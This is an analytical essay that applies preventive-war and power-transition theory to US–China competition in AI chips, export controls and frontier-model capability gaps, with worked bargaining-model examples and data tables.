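***q*·min(*d*, *p* − *c*) > [(1 − *δ*) / *δ*] × (1 − *p* + *c*)**

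The left side is the loss the state expects in each later period. On the right, 1 − *p* + *c* is how much more the state gets this period from taking the whole stake than from fighting. The fraction in front of it is small when the state cares a lot about the future, so a patient state gives less weight to what it is offered today.

If *p* = 0.7, *c* = 0.2, *d* = 0.4 and *δ* = 0.9, war is worth 5 in total. Waiting is worth 5.5 if the decline never comes and 1.9 if it does, so the state prefers war when *q* is above about 0.14. If *δ* is 0.6 instead, war is worth 1.25, and waiting is worth 1.75 without the decline and 1.15 with it. The state then prefers war only when *q* is above about 0.83.

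*δ* can be read as a measure of how soon the decline will arrive. If leaders discount the future by 5 per cent a year, a *δ* of 0.9 means a period of about two years, and 0.6 means about ten. The same decline is much more dangerous two years away than ten, because the rising state has less time to make concessions to keep the peace. The table gives the value of *q* above which war is preferable, with *p* and *c* unchanged.

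| Depth of decline (*d*) | *δ* = 0.9 | *δ* = 0.8 | *δ* = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.56 | never | never |
| 0.2 | 0.28 | 0.63 | never |
| 0.4 | 0.14 | 0.31 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.67 |

In this model, a shallower decline can favour war as strongly as a deeper one if it is more likely. At *δ* = 0.9, a decline of 0.2 with a probability of 28 per cent is as dangerous as a decline of 0.4 with a probability of 14 per cent. A decline of less than about 0.06 does not justify war even if it is certain. The table also shows that, because *q* depends on present policies, a reform could make peace the better choice. It would do so if it cut the probability of a 0.4 decline from 50 to 10 per cent and did not cost too much.

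In the model, a decline deeper than 0.5 has no further effect, because at 0.5 the declining state already loses everything it could have bargained for. Copeland would probably disagree, because a state that falls far enough may be conquered, which is worse than getting nothing in negotiations.

Copeland emphasises how deep and certain the decline is, but in Powell's argument its speed matters as well. Suppose the fall of 0.4 is certain but comes in eight equal steps, one per period. At *δ* = 0.9 the rising state can now always offer enough to prevent war. It must offer the declining state 95 per cent of the stake in the first period and still 60 per cent in the eighth, whereas half would have been enough without any decline. A slow decline therefore allows a peaceful bargain only if the rising state is extremely generous while it is still the weaker side. It is hard to imagine Russia offering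 Germany anything like this in 1914.

The result also depends on who makes the offers in later negotiations. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, lets the rising state make them, as do Liu and Wen, and the inequality above uses the same assumption. In the preventive-war example in his 2006 article, Powell has the declining state make the later offers and keep whatever the two sides save by avoiding war. If war also lowers the rising state's payoff by 0.2 per period, the declining state can keep 0.5 per period after the decline, rather than the 0.1 it keeps when the rising state makes the offers. At *δ* = 0.9, waiting is then worth 5.5 even if the decline is certain, which is more than the 5 it would get from war. The numbers in the table are therefore close to a worst case, which a state that expects to be weak may well assume, perhaps wrongly.

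Liu and Wen add that the rising state may be able to keep the peace by making victory less valuable. In their model, two states divide the gains from trade, and the rising state can leave trade barriers in place so that there is less to fight over. This weakens the declining state's motive for a preventive war, whether a trade war or a military one, but leaves both states poorer than they would be with open trade.

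### When war costs too much to choose

If war is costly enough, even a deep and certain decline is no reason to start one. In the example with *δ* = 0.9, a war that costs 0.6 per period is worth no more in total to the declining state than the whole stake for a single period, so the rising state can always offer enough to prevent it. Once *c* reaches *p*, here 0.7, the declining state gains nothing from war and will not choose it even if the rising state offers nothing. The left side of the inequality is then zero, while the right side is still positive. Nuclear war is plausibly this costly, since even the winner could lose most of its cities.

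The leaders of a nuclear state may still fear decline, so Copeland also looks at risky steps short of war. In his theory, leaders choose the policy that gives their state the best chance of survival. Wikisum lists five options, from hardest to softest: starting a war, starting a crisis, deterring or containing the rival, doing nothing, and accommodating it. A government can start a crisis, for instance with a blockade or an ultimatum, without intending to fight.

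The bargaining model cannot explain why leaders would do this, because once *c* reaches *p* the declining state ends up with nothing in later negotiations whether it declines or not. A simple calculation of the chance of survival, again with invented numbers, works better. Suppose leaders believe that their state has an 80 per cent chance of deep decline if they do nothing, and that a state in deep decline has a 10 per cent chance of later being destroyed. Doing nothing then gives their state a 92 per cent chance of survival, compared with 20 per cent if they start a nuclear war. A crisis that ends peacefully would cut the chance of decline to 30 per cent and raise the chance of survival to 97 per cent. On these figures, starting the crisis improves the state's chance of survival if the chance that it leads to war is below about 6.5 per cent.

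If decline were only 30 per cent likely to begin with, the crisis would achieve nothing and no risk would be worth taking. Leaders convinced that decline is inevitable will therefore accept more danger, even when they would never choose war deliberately. They may also misjudge the danger. If the real chance of war is 15 per cent, the crisis lowers the state's chance of survival to about 85 per cent. Copeland describes several ways a crisis can get out of control. Leaders who would have preferred the old status quo may fight because backing down would make them look weak, or strike first because they expect the other side to attack.

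### Three tests for any decline

The first question about a decline is whether the rival is ahead in its base of engineers, money and factories or only in current results, such as a better fighter aircraft or AI model this year. If the rival is ahead only in results, the state can expect to recover. If the rival has the larger base, any recovery is likely to be temporary. Leaders can easily confuse the two, because a striking result may look like evidence of a stronger base. Some Americans drew that conclusion from Sputnik in 1957, but the United States still had the much larger economy, and it landed astronauts on the Moon twelve years later.

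A state that is behind may not be able to close the gap by spending more. Before 1914, Germany could buy more guns, but no amount of spending would have given it a population as large as Russia's. Spending also achieves little if the rival can match it, and Eisenhower's letter shows that even a rich country may worry about paying for arms indefinitely. Still, the ability to spend more is a reason to doubt that sudden, large losses of power are common. Powell points out that states can move resources from civilian uses to arms, so a country whose economy suffers a setback need not lose the same amount of military power. A state with a large base can keep this up for longer.

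Finally, leaders have to judge whether their own remedy will take effect before the rival's gains do. In 1914 Russia's military build-up was about three years from completion, and no German reform could have enlarged Germany's base enough by then. The United States had longer in 1945, because the Soviet Union first had to rebuild its economy and develop an atomic bomb. Even so, the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in 1949, several years earlier than American intelligence had thought most likely.

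## Chips and computing capacity: output today or a base for tomorrow?

A country's strength in AI chips has three parts: the chips already running in its data centres, the new chips it gets each year, and its ability to design and make more. Arguments about who is ahead often mix these up. The United States, for example, looks very strong because it has most of the world's installed AI chips, but its position looks less secure once manufacturing is considered, because foreign factories make nearly all of those chips.

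### How a chip is made

Nvidia, the American company that supplies most of the world's AI compute, designs chips but has them made at a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other firms. The foundry uses lithography, which projects patterns of light onto a disc of silicon (a wafer), to form billions of tiny switches called transistors. The most advanced lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light to form the smallest transistors, so more fit on a chip. Other factories make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that supply data fast enough to keep the processor working. A packaging plant then joins the processor and the memory into one unit.

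The step with the least capacity limits the output of finished chips. A country with plenty of processors but little HBM cannot make many good AI chips, even if it makes more processors.

A single Taiwanese foundry, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. Nvidia buys its high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Export controls stop China's leading foundry, SMIC, from buying extreme ultraviolet lithography machines.

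Chips differ so much in speed that counting them is misleading, so analysts convert them into H100-equivalents, named after a chip Nvidia began shipping in 2022. A chip that can do twice as many calculations per second as an H100 counts as two.

### Where chips belong on Copeland's scales

Installed chips are mainly a form of economic power. Companies buy them to make money by running chatbots, choosing advertisements and renting out computing time, and national product includes what customers pay for these services. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI hardware, estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

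Installed chips arguably count as potential power because a data centre is much easier to convert to military use than a shipyard. A shipyard needs new designs and months of work to switch from ferries to landing ships, while a data centre could use the same chips to choose advertisements in the morning and search satellite images in the afternoon. There is also a lot of computing capacity to redirect, since Epoch AI thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to the leading AI developers.

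How far this argument holds depends on what the armed forces have ready to run. If they already have a suitable model, the data, and a legal right to take over the machines, the data centre is like the trained reservist, and that use is military power under the sorting rule. If they would first have to train a new model, which usually takes months, the military use is only potential until they finish. If they have nothing useful to run, more chips will not help them. Whenever they take over the machines, the economy loses whatever the chips were doing before. Most of today's data centres are probably best described as economic power with an unusually short conversion time.

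New chips are also economic power, but not only for the country that uses them. When an American company buys an Nvidia chip, the part of the price that pays for Nvidia's design adds to American national product, and the part that pays for TSMC's work adds to Taiwan's. A chip waiting in a warehouse for a building or electricity is potential power. Epoch AI notes that delivered chips may take time to come online, so sales figures can overstate usable capacity.

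The ability to make chips is the best candidate for potential power. This year's national product includes the chips a foundry sells this year, but not its engineers' ability to make better ones in three years. The Bucy Report of 1976, which shaped US controls on exports to the Soviet Union, drew a similar line by defining technology as the "specific know-how" needed to design and manufacture a product, as distinct from the product itself. A country with this know-how can replace the chips it loses or wears out without depending on others to sell it more.

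### How fast chips lose value

An old chip can still do as many calculations as when it was installed, but newer chips do the same work more cheaply. By January 2026, less than a tenth of Nvidia's AI revenue came from the H100 and most came from the much newer B300, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. These figures show how quickly buyers move to a new generation, not how quickly the old one becomes useless. In the third quarter of 2026, Chinese customers still paid $2.4 billion for Hopper chips, the H100's generation, because American rules kept them from buying anything better.

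For relative power, how fast everyone else is adding chips matters more. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that the computing power of chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's total stock has grown even faster, by a factor of 3.3 a year since 2022, to 17.1 million H100-equivalents.

Suppose the world's stock grows 2.5 times in a year and nobody retires any chips. At the end of the year, 40 per cent of the stock is old and 60 per cent is new. If a country starts with a share *s* of the stock and gets a share *f* of the new chips, its share at the end of the year is:

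0.4*s* + 0.6*f*

A country that starts with 10 per cent of the stock but gets only 3 per cent of the new chips has 5.8 per cent after one year, 4.1 per cent after two and 3.4 per cent after three. A country that gets no new chips falls from 10 per cent to 0.6 per cent in three years.

While AI compute is growing this fast, a country's lead in installed chips is a poor guide to whether it will still lead in three years. That depends more on its yearly supply of new chips and, in the longer run, on its ability to increase that supply. Countries could rely on steel mills and railways for much longer because these kept their value for decades. If growth in AI compute slows, installed chips will also keep their value for longer.

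### Each country's share of AI compute

The most recent estimate, in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, is that 72 per cent of the AI compute supplied since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China, including the chips China makes itself. Epoch based these figures on customs records and estimates of domestic production.

An earlier estimate, for May 2025, put the United States' share of computing capacity in known clusters (large groups of connected chips) at about three-quarters and China's at 15 per cent. China's share did not necessarily fall between the two estimates, because their methods differ. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), the cluster data cover only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's capacity but are broadly representative of its distribution between countries. Staff at the Federal Reserve (2026) treat the Chinese figures as a lower bound,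 because China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

Customs records have a different weakness because smugglers falsify them. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch thinks this gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips.

Epoch AI estimates chip smuggling into China in two ways. One starts from reported cases of chips leaving legitimate supply chains and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other starts from the sellers of smuggled chips inside China and how much they trade. Every smuggled chip must pass through both stages, so the two estimates should roughly agree, and they overlap substantially. The result is between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents through 2025, with a median of 660,000, roughly a third of China's total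 compute.

That median implies that China had about 2 million H100-equivalents, of which some 1.3 million were not smuggled. Adding the low and high smuggling estimates to the 1.3 million gives a total of between 1.6 and 2.9 million, or 9 to 17 per cent of Stanford HAI's figure for the world stock. Uncertainty about smuggling alone changes China's share by a factor of nearly two, but even the highest figure leaves China far behind the United States.

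### Huawei and Nvidia

Huawei, a telecommunications company, is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI has compared its output with Nvidia's:

| Epoch AI's estimates | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips, 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| Output in H100-equivalents, 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip, 2026 | 0.6 | 3.9 |

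Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each has about a seventh of the computing power, so its total computing output is less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's. Even this comparison overstates China's position, because it leaves out other American designers. Google's chips, which it designs with the American company Broadcom, added 2 million H100-equivalents in the third quarter of 2026. China has other designers, such as Cambricon, but they compete with Huawei for the same scarce memory.

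Memory is the main limit on Huawei's output. Of the 1.5 million chips in 2026, only about 240,000 use HBM made in China. Another 750,000 use slower memory that Chinese firms can make in large quantities. The remaining 510,000 rely on smuggled HBM or a stockpile that Chinese firms built before American controls on HBM began. Epoch expects the stockpile to run out in 2026.

Epoch then estimates what Huawei could make with Chinese HBM alone. In 2026, Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it produces almost 200 times as much computing capacity. By 2028, Chinese memory makers should have cut the memory gap to 11 times. But Nvidia's chips improve faster, which widens the gap in compute per gigabyte to about 9 times, so Nvidia still produces about 100 times as much.

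These figures are uncertain, and they measure theoretical capacity. Epoch starts from an outside firm's estimates of how many wafers the memory makers process, then assumes what proportion of the chips work and how many Huawei gets. It infers the amount of smuggled HBM partly from unusually high revenues at two distributors of Samsung products, and calls that estimate highly speculative. For 2025, the US Department of Commerce estimated that Huawei could make only 200,000 AI chips, a quarter of Epoch's later figure. Nvidia's software also lets its chips reach more of their theoretical speed than Huawei's do. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, tried to train a model on Huawei chips with help from Huawei's engineers, but had to go back to Nvidia's.

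Huawei does better on some other measures. Measured by memory bandwidth, the speed at which chips move data to and from memory, its output of chips using Chinese HBM rises from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028. Bandwidth limits many tasks more than raw speed does. Huawei is also good at connecting large numbers of weaker chips, but a large system still needs enough chips to fill it. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

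### When the base lies abroad

Chips can be located in one country, owned by a company from another and used by a company from a third. For example, a Chinese company can rent American chips in a Malaysian data centre that belongs to a Singaporean firm. The chips add to China's economic power because the Chinese company trains its model on them. They add much less to the base China could rely on in a war, because the owner can end the contract and the United States can pressure the owner. American companies' data centres abroad are more secure for the United States, though a host government could still seize them.

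The same question applies to factories. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, a 2025 interview, the former US official Chris McGuire describes two separate production systems. American companies design chips that Taiwan mostly makes, while China now has to design and make its own. The American system is far more productive, but its most important factories are about 100 miles from the Chinese coast.

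If a war over Taiwan destroyed the island's chip factories, the United States would keep its installed chips but lose most of its ability to add more. Applying Epoch's shares to Stanford HAI's estimate of the world stock gives the United States about 12.3 million H100-equivalents and China 1.7 million. Huawei would need about twelve years to make up the difference at its 2026 production rate, or a little more than one year if its output grew tenfold. Taiwan's factories therefore count as part of the American base for future capacity only as long as the United States can rely on access to them, which it would be least able to do during a war.

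Chinese leaders would not necessarily gain from this. In a separate study, Epoch used input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to estimate that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to a disruption in chip supplies. The estimate covers all chips, and China could lose more economically even while the gap in AI chips narrowed.

### American rules in late 2026

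The United States first required licences for exports of advanced AI chips to China in 2022. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a Hopper chip, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 per cent of the proceeds (ABC News, *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy*, 2026). In January 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its presumption against such licences with case-by-case review. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Relaxes Export License Review for H200 Chips to China and Macau*, exporters had to show that the compute they sent would be at most half of what they shipped to American customers and would not go to military users.

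Sales stayed far below that limit. 凤凰网's *H200流入中国 英伟达坦言相关营收占比不足1%* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the H200 made up less than 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, and that ByteDance and Tencent, two large Chinese internet companies, had each received about 10,000 chips. Sales reached $2.4 billion in the next quarter. If each chip cost about $30,000, that was 80,000 chips, slightly more than Huawei makes in a month.

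On 17 November Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, told analysts that the company was no longer shipping Hopper chips to China (Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026)). She did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent (The Express Tribune's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026)).

A new BIS rule on rented chips took effect two days later, and American controls now depend on who uses the chips as well as where they are. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026), explains that exporters now need a licence to supply any data centre, anywhere, that they know will provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China. The threshold is low, at about 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such companies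 have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, notes that Chinese companies' own foreign branches have needed a licence to receive such chips since 2023.

### Do the controls keep China's base small?

In 2019 Huawei designed what was, on paper, the most powerful AI chip in the world, and TSMC made it. The United States then cut Huawei off from TSMC. Huawei made no more AI chips until 2024, and its 2024 chip was substantially worse than the 2019 one. Huawei still knew how to design chips, so McGuire argues that losing access to TSMC's factories is the most plausible explanation. McGuire thinks China can learn to make almost anything for itself, but that EUV lithography machines, the most complicated machines ever built, will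 be the hardest.

Smuggling does not seem to change this. Epoch considers an extreme case in which Huawei smuggles ten times as much HBM in 2028 as it gets from Chinese suppliers, at a cost of more than $40 billion. Huawei's output would still be about 11 per cent of Nvidia's.

Critics reply that export controls speed up the growth of China's chip industry by giving it customers. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has called conceding the Chinese market "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Epoch thinks the controls have held Huawei back, but it also describes how they might help. Chinese AI developers who cannot get Nvidia chips have to use Huawei's, and they find faults that Huawei can fix. The improved chips and software then attract more developers. Nvidia improved its own software in much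 the same way. *Escape Velocity*, a report by the market analysis firm Futurum, estimates that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose from $340 million in late 2023 to $4.73 billion in late 2025. Futurum expects China to catch up in the most advanced memory by 2028.

Futurum's and Epoch's forecasts conflict less than they appear to, because Chinese firms could learn to make a modern type of high-bandwidth memory by 2028 and still make far less of it than their rivals. Revenue is also a poor measure of China's base for future production, because some of the chips Huawei sold in 2025 contained foreign processors and memory that the company can no longer easily get.

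Much of the disagreement comes from treating the controls as one policy. Controls on finished chips increase demand for Huawei's products, while controls on lithography machines and high-bandwidth memory limit how many it can supply. Chinese companies now want more AI chips than Chinese factories can make, so extra demand cannot raise Huawei's output much. The critics' argument will become stronger if supply catches up, because demand would then limit Huawei's sales more than memory would. It is also unclear how much demand American sales would take away from Chinese chipmakers. IFP, an American research group, noted that Chinese regulators had banned purchases of two weaker Nvidia chips, ostensibly to promote Chinese ones.

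Both sides may be right about different periods. Export controls could keep China's base small until 2030 and leave it with a more independent industry afterwards. In Copeland's terms, the United States would have delayed its decline but made it harder to stop later, because it would have fewer supplies left to withhold from China. The controls could also alarm China's leaders, as the American oil embargo of 1941 alarmed Japan's.

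### The comparison with CoCom

The United States and its allies ran a similar system during the Cold War through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which lasted from 1949 to 1994. It included most NATO members and Japan, and it restricted the Soviet bloc's purchases of technologies with both civilian and military uses, such as computers and machine tools. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, an article in the *Texas National Security Review*, uses CoCom's history to argue that the controls on China will probably weaken over time.

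CoCom seems to have had some effect. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export controls, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics contributed to an American lead of two to five years. But soon after, the CIA found that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in military uses of integrated circuits. In 1987 American analysts discovered that Soviet submarines had become much quieter, helped by milling machines that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had sold in violation of CoCom's rules.

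According to the article, the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because its economy could not absorb and spread the technology it did obtain. China's firms are good at this, so any technology that gets through should help China more than it helped the Soviet Union. This seems to be the article's best point. It weakens the argument that controls will work against China because they worked against the Soviet Union, though it does not show that China can get the particular things it lacks, such as EUV machines, which are much harder to smuggle than chips and even harder to copy.

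Mountain's figure of two to five years is close to Epoch's estimate that Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's and will stay that far behind until at least 2030. The performance gap can grow even if the lag in years stays the same. On paper, Nvidia's best chip is now about 7 times as fast as Huawei's, and Epoch expects the ratio to reach about 17.5 next year.

The article also argues that lists of controlled goods tend to grow, which annoys allies and makes enforcement harder. AI chips may soon be an example. Huawei cannot get EUV machines, so it plans to stack two layers of processor, a technique it calls LogicFolding, and to use it in AI chips from 2030. The controls do not cover most of the machines that bond the layers together. The Dutch company Besi, a leading maker of these machines, got about 27 per cent of its sales from China in the first half of 2025 and 45 per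 cent by the fourth quarter. American officials who want to block this route will have to ask allies to give up growing sales to China.

### Which changes would matter

The most important sign that the base is shifting would be Chinese factories overcoming one of the limits that now hold Huawei back. For example, SMIC might start mass-producing transistors well beyond its present generation, or a Chinese company might build a working EUV machine, which Epoch does not expect before 2030. Faster growth in HBM production would also count, if most of the memory works.

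Huawei is trying LogicFolding on small phone chips first, and success there would be only weak evidence that folded AI chips are coming. Epoch calculates that if 70 per cent of such phone chips are free of defects, only about 12 per cent of chips the size of a large AI processor would be. Each stack needs two defect-free chips, so about half the stacks of phone chips would work, but only about 1 per cent of the stacks of large chips.

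America's base for future computing capacity would become more secure if a large part of TSMC's most advanced production moved to the United States, and much weaker if Taiwan's factories became unavailable. Neither event would at first change the number of chips in American data centres.

A quarter of strong H200 sales, a new smuggling route or a change in licensing policy is more like a power oscillation. It can add tens or hundreds of thousands of chips to China's stock, but it doesn't improve China's ability to make them, and a government can reverse it. Huawei's output in 2026 is also partly an oscillation, because a third of its chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled memory. If output dips when the stockpile runs out, the dip will not mean that China's industry is failing.

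The choice of measure could mislead leaders here as badly as it can with GDP. Between 2025 and 2026 the number of AI chips rose by 88 per cent at Huawei and 31 per cent at Nvidia. If both kept growing at those rates, Huawei would overtake Nvidia in chip numbers in 2030. But even in Epoch's optimistic scenario for Chinese memory, Huawei would produce in 2030 only 12 to 18 per cent of the compute that Nvidia is likely to produce in 2028.

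## Frontier models: weapon, product or research workforce?

The owner of a frontier model can copy its weights onto as many chips as are free, so the model can do many jobs at once, although each chip can do only one at a time. One copy might search an enemy's software for weak points while another answers a bank's customers and a third works on a problem in chemistry. The same model can therefore count as military, economic and potential power at once, so the rule for sorting assets has to apply to what each copy is doing.

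### One model, three uses

A model adds to military power once the armed forces can use it, for example to break into an enemy's computers or plan an operation. Two government bodies, the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), test models on a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average, and the best completed the attack in six or seven attempts out of ten. Nobody defends the simulated network, so a real target would be harder. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, judged in *Red Lines* (2026) that leading Chinese models could already support intelligence analysis and operational planning. High energy use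 and slow responses had so far prevented wide deployment.

The same skill becomes economic power when a company pays to have its own network tested. Z.ai, a Beijing developer also known as Zhipu, took in $105 million in 2025, and CAISI (2026) notes that its revenue has doubled every year since 2022. How much a model adds to output also depends on what it costs to run. When CAISI (2026) evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, the Chinese model was cheaper than the most comparable American one on five of seven tests. But by December, Z.ai's GLM-5.4 cost $5.08 per task, against $1.01 for a better-scoring OpenAI model, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026) ("Chinese models all fall out of the top ten: has the China–US AI gap widened again?").

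Research that a model could do but has not yet done is potential power. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a large collection of capable AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, to a skilled workforce. Copeland similarly counts population and education as potential power. Turning a model's potential into research results takes computing time, a well-chosen question and often a physical experiment.

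AI models can turn potential into results quickly in mathematics because it needs no physical experiments. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used one of the company's models in July 2026 to find better attacks on two cryptographic methods. One was HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and the other was a deliberately weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic published both attacks, so China could use the findings too, and they added little to American power relative to China's.

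### The cryptography announcement of December 2026

The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced on 5 December are more serious, because they affect some of the cryptography that now protects the internet. Researchers at the two companies found them separately while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers.

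Both companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They named no algorithm, restricted access to the findings, and are withholding their methods and the exact timeline. They also plan to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had intended.

The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026) points out that the government's own warnings, issued on 2 December, differ in tone. The National Security Agency, writing alone, called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information", while a joint statement by three federal bodies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both could be true if an attacker would need much more work or computing capacity to exploit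 the weaknesses, but the announcements don't settle this.

Before the tests, the ability to find such flaws was potential power. The discoveries themselves are harder to classify. They would be military power if American agencies could already use them to read or forge a rival's messages. Nobody has announced a working attack, so on the public evidence they are still potential power, and it is unknown how much more work an attack would take. They are hardly economic power, because neither company is selling the findings and the most immediate effect on businesses will be the cost of replacing their encryption.

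Whatever military value the discoveries have will probably shrink as systems move to the new standards, leaving fewer targets. A rival may also find the same flaws, as two companies have already done independently, and Anthropic and OpenAI both note that American laboratories are not the only ones. In the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) recall that British intelligence discovered public-key cryptography and kept it secret for years before it appeared in the open literature. Mathematical facts are harder to protect than blueprints because a clever enough person or model can work them out without stealing anything.

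### How far behind are Chinese models?

How long an American discovery of this kind stays exclusive depends partly on the frontier gap, the time by which Chinese models trail American ones. Epoch AI measures it by combining many benchmarks, or standard tests, into one score. For each day, Epoch takes the best Chinese score and calculates how long ago an American model first beat it. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the gap averaged seven months and ranged from four to fourteen. It was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, released in March 2023.

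CAISI borrows a method from school examinations, called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions, and estimates the ability of the models and the difficulty of the tasks together. If a model has ability *a* and a task has difficulty *b*, the model's chance of solving the task is:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

CAISI used 16 benchmarks and 35 models for its comparison over time, and gave equal weight to cyber security, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. On its scale, a model has an even chance at a task whose difficulty equals its ability, and 200 more points of ability triple the odds of solving a task. DeepSeek V4 Pro, the best Chinese model CAISI had tested by then, scored 800, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. If DeepSeek's model solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it about 93 per cent of the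 time. CAISI put the gap at about eight months.

Epoch AI found a smaller gap for early 2026, with the best open-weight models trailing the best closed ones by four months on average. This is roughly a comparison of China with the United States, because nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight and the best American ones are closed.

Some of the difference between four months and eight may come from how analysts count. The best score rises in jumps as new models come out, and the blogger scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to measure the gap. Suppose the best American score is 50 in January and rises to 60 in July, and a Chinese model scores 55 in December. The gap is five months counting from the July model and eleven counting from the January one. A straight line between the two American scores passes 55 in April, which makes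 the gap eight months. Epoch's method for comparing the two countries would give five months, and CAISI's trend lines would give eight.

A gap in months can also look small when the gap in ability is large. Epoch's four-month gap corresponded to 8 points on its index. That is about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which took OpenAI roughly eight months to achieve.

The reported trend changed direction during 2026. In the spring, Stanford HAI declared the gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with the best American model only 2.7 per cent ahead (Business Today, 2026). Bloomberg Intelligence's figure for June was 6 per cent, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). In September, a Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind,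 according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. In October, the state-owned China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of around 3 per cent.

By late November, however, Ahmed (2026) warned of a gap of up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. On 8 December no Chinese model was in the top ten of a ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm. The best one, MiniMax-M4, was 18 points behind the leader. In January the gap had been 4 points. Huxiu attributes the change partly to a new version of the test, which gives more weight to non-public questions and to long, complex tasks. New American models also contributed, raising the best American score by 7 points in little more than a month, while the best Chinese score rose by 1.

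### Why benchmarks can mislead

V4 Pro was about two months behind American models on the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own report, and eight months behind on CAISI's tests. A developer can choose the tests on which its model does well, whereas CAISI committed to its tests in advance. Some of CAISI's tests were also private, which matters because questions from a public benchmark can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then do better on the test than on similar work it has not seen.

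Easy tests also hide differences between models. In the CAISI results below, the two models score almost the same in mathematics, where neither has much room to improve, but their scores differ widely on some harder tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME-2025) | 100% | 97% |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Software engineering (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
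| Rewriting programs in another language (PortBench, non-public) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract reasoning (ARC-AGI-2, non-public set) | 79% | 46% |
| Computer security (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% |

For the same reason, a gap expressed as a percentage of the score means little. If one model scores 98 and another 96, the gap is about 2 per cent, but the second model makes twice as many mistakes. CAISI's estimate of eight months deserves more weight than the 3 and 6 per cent gaps in the news reports, although it dates from the spring and later American models may have widened the gap.

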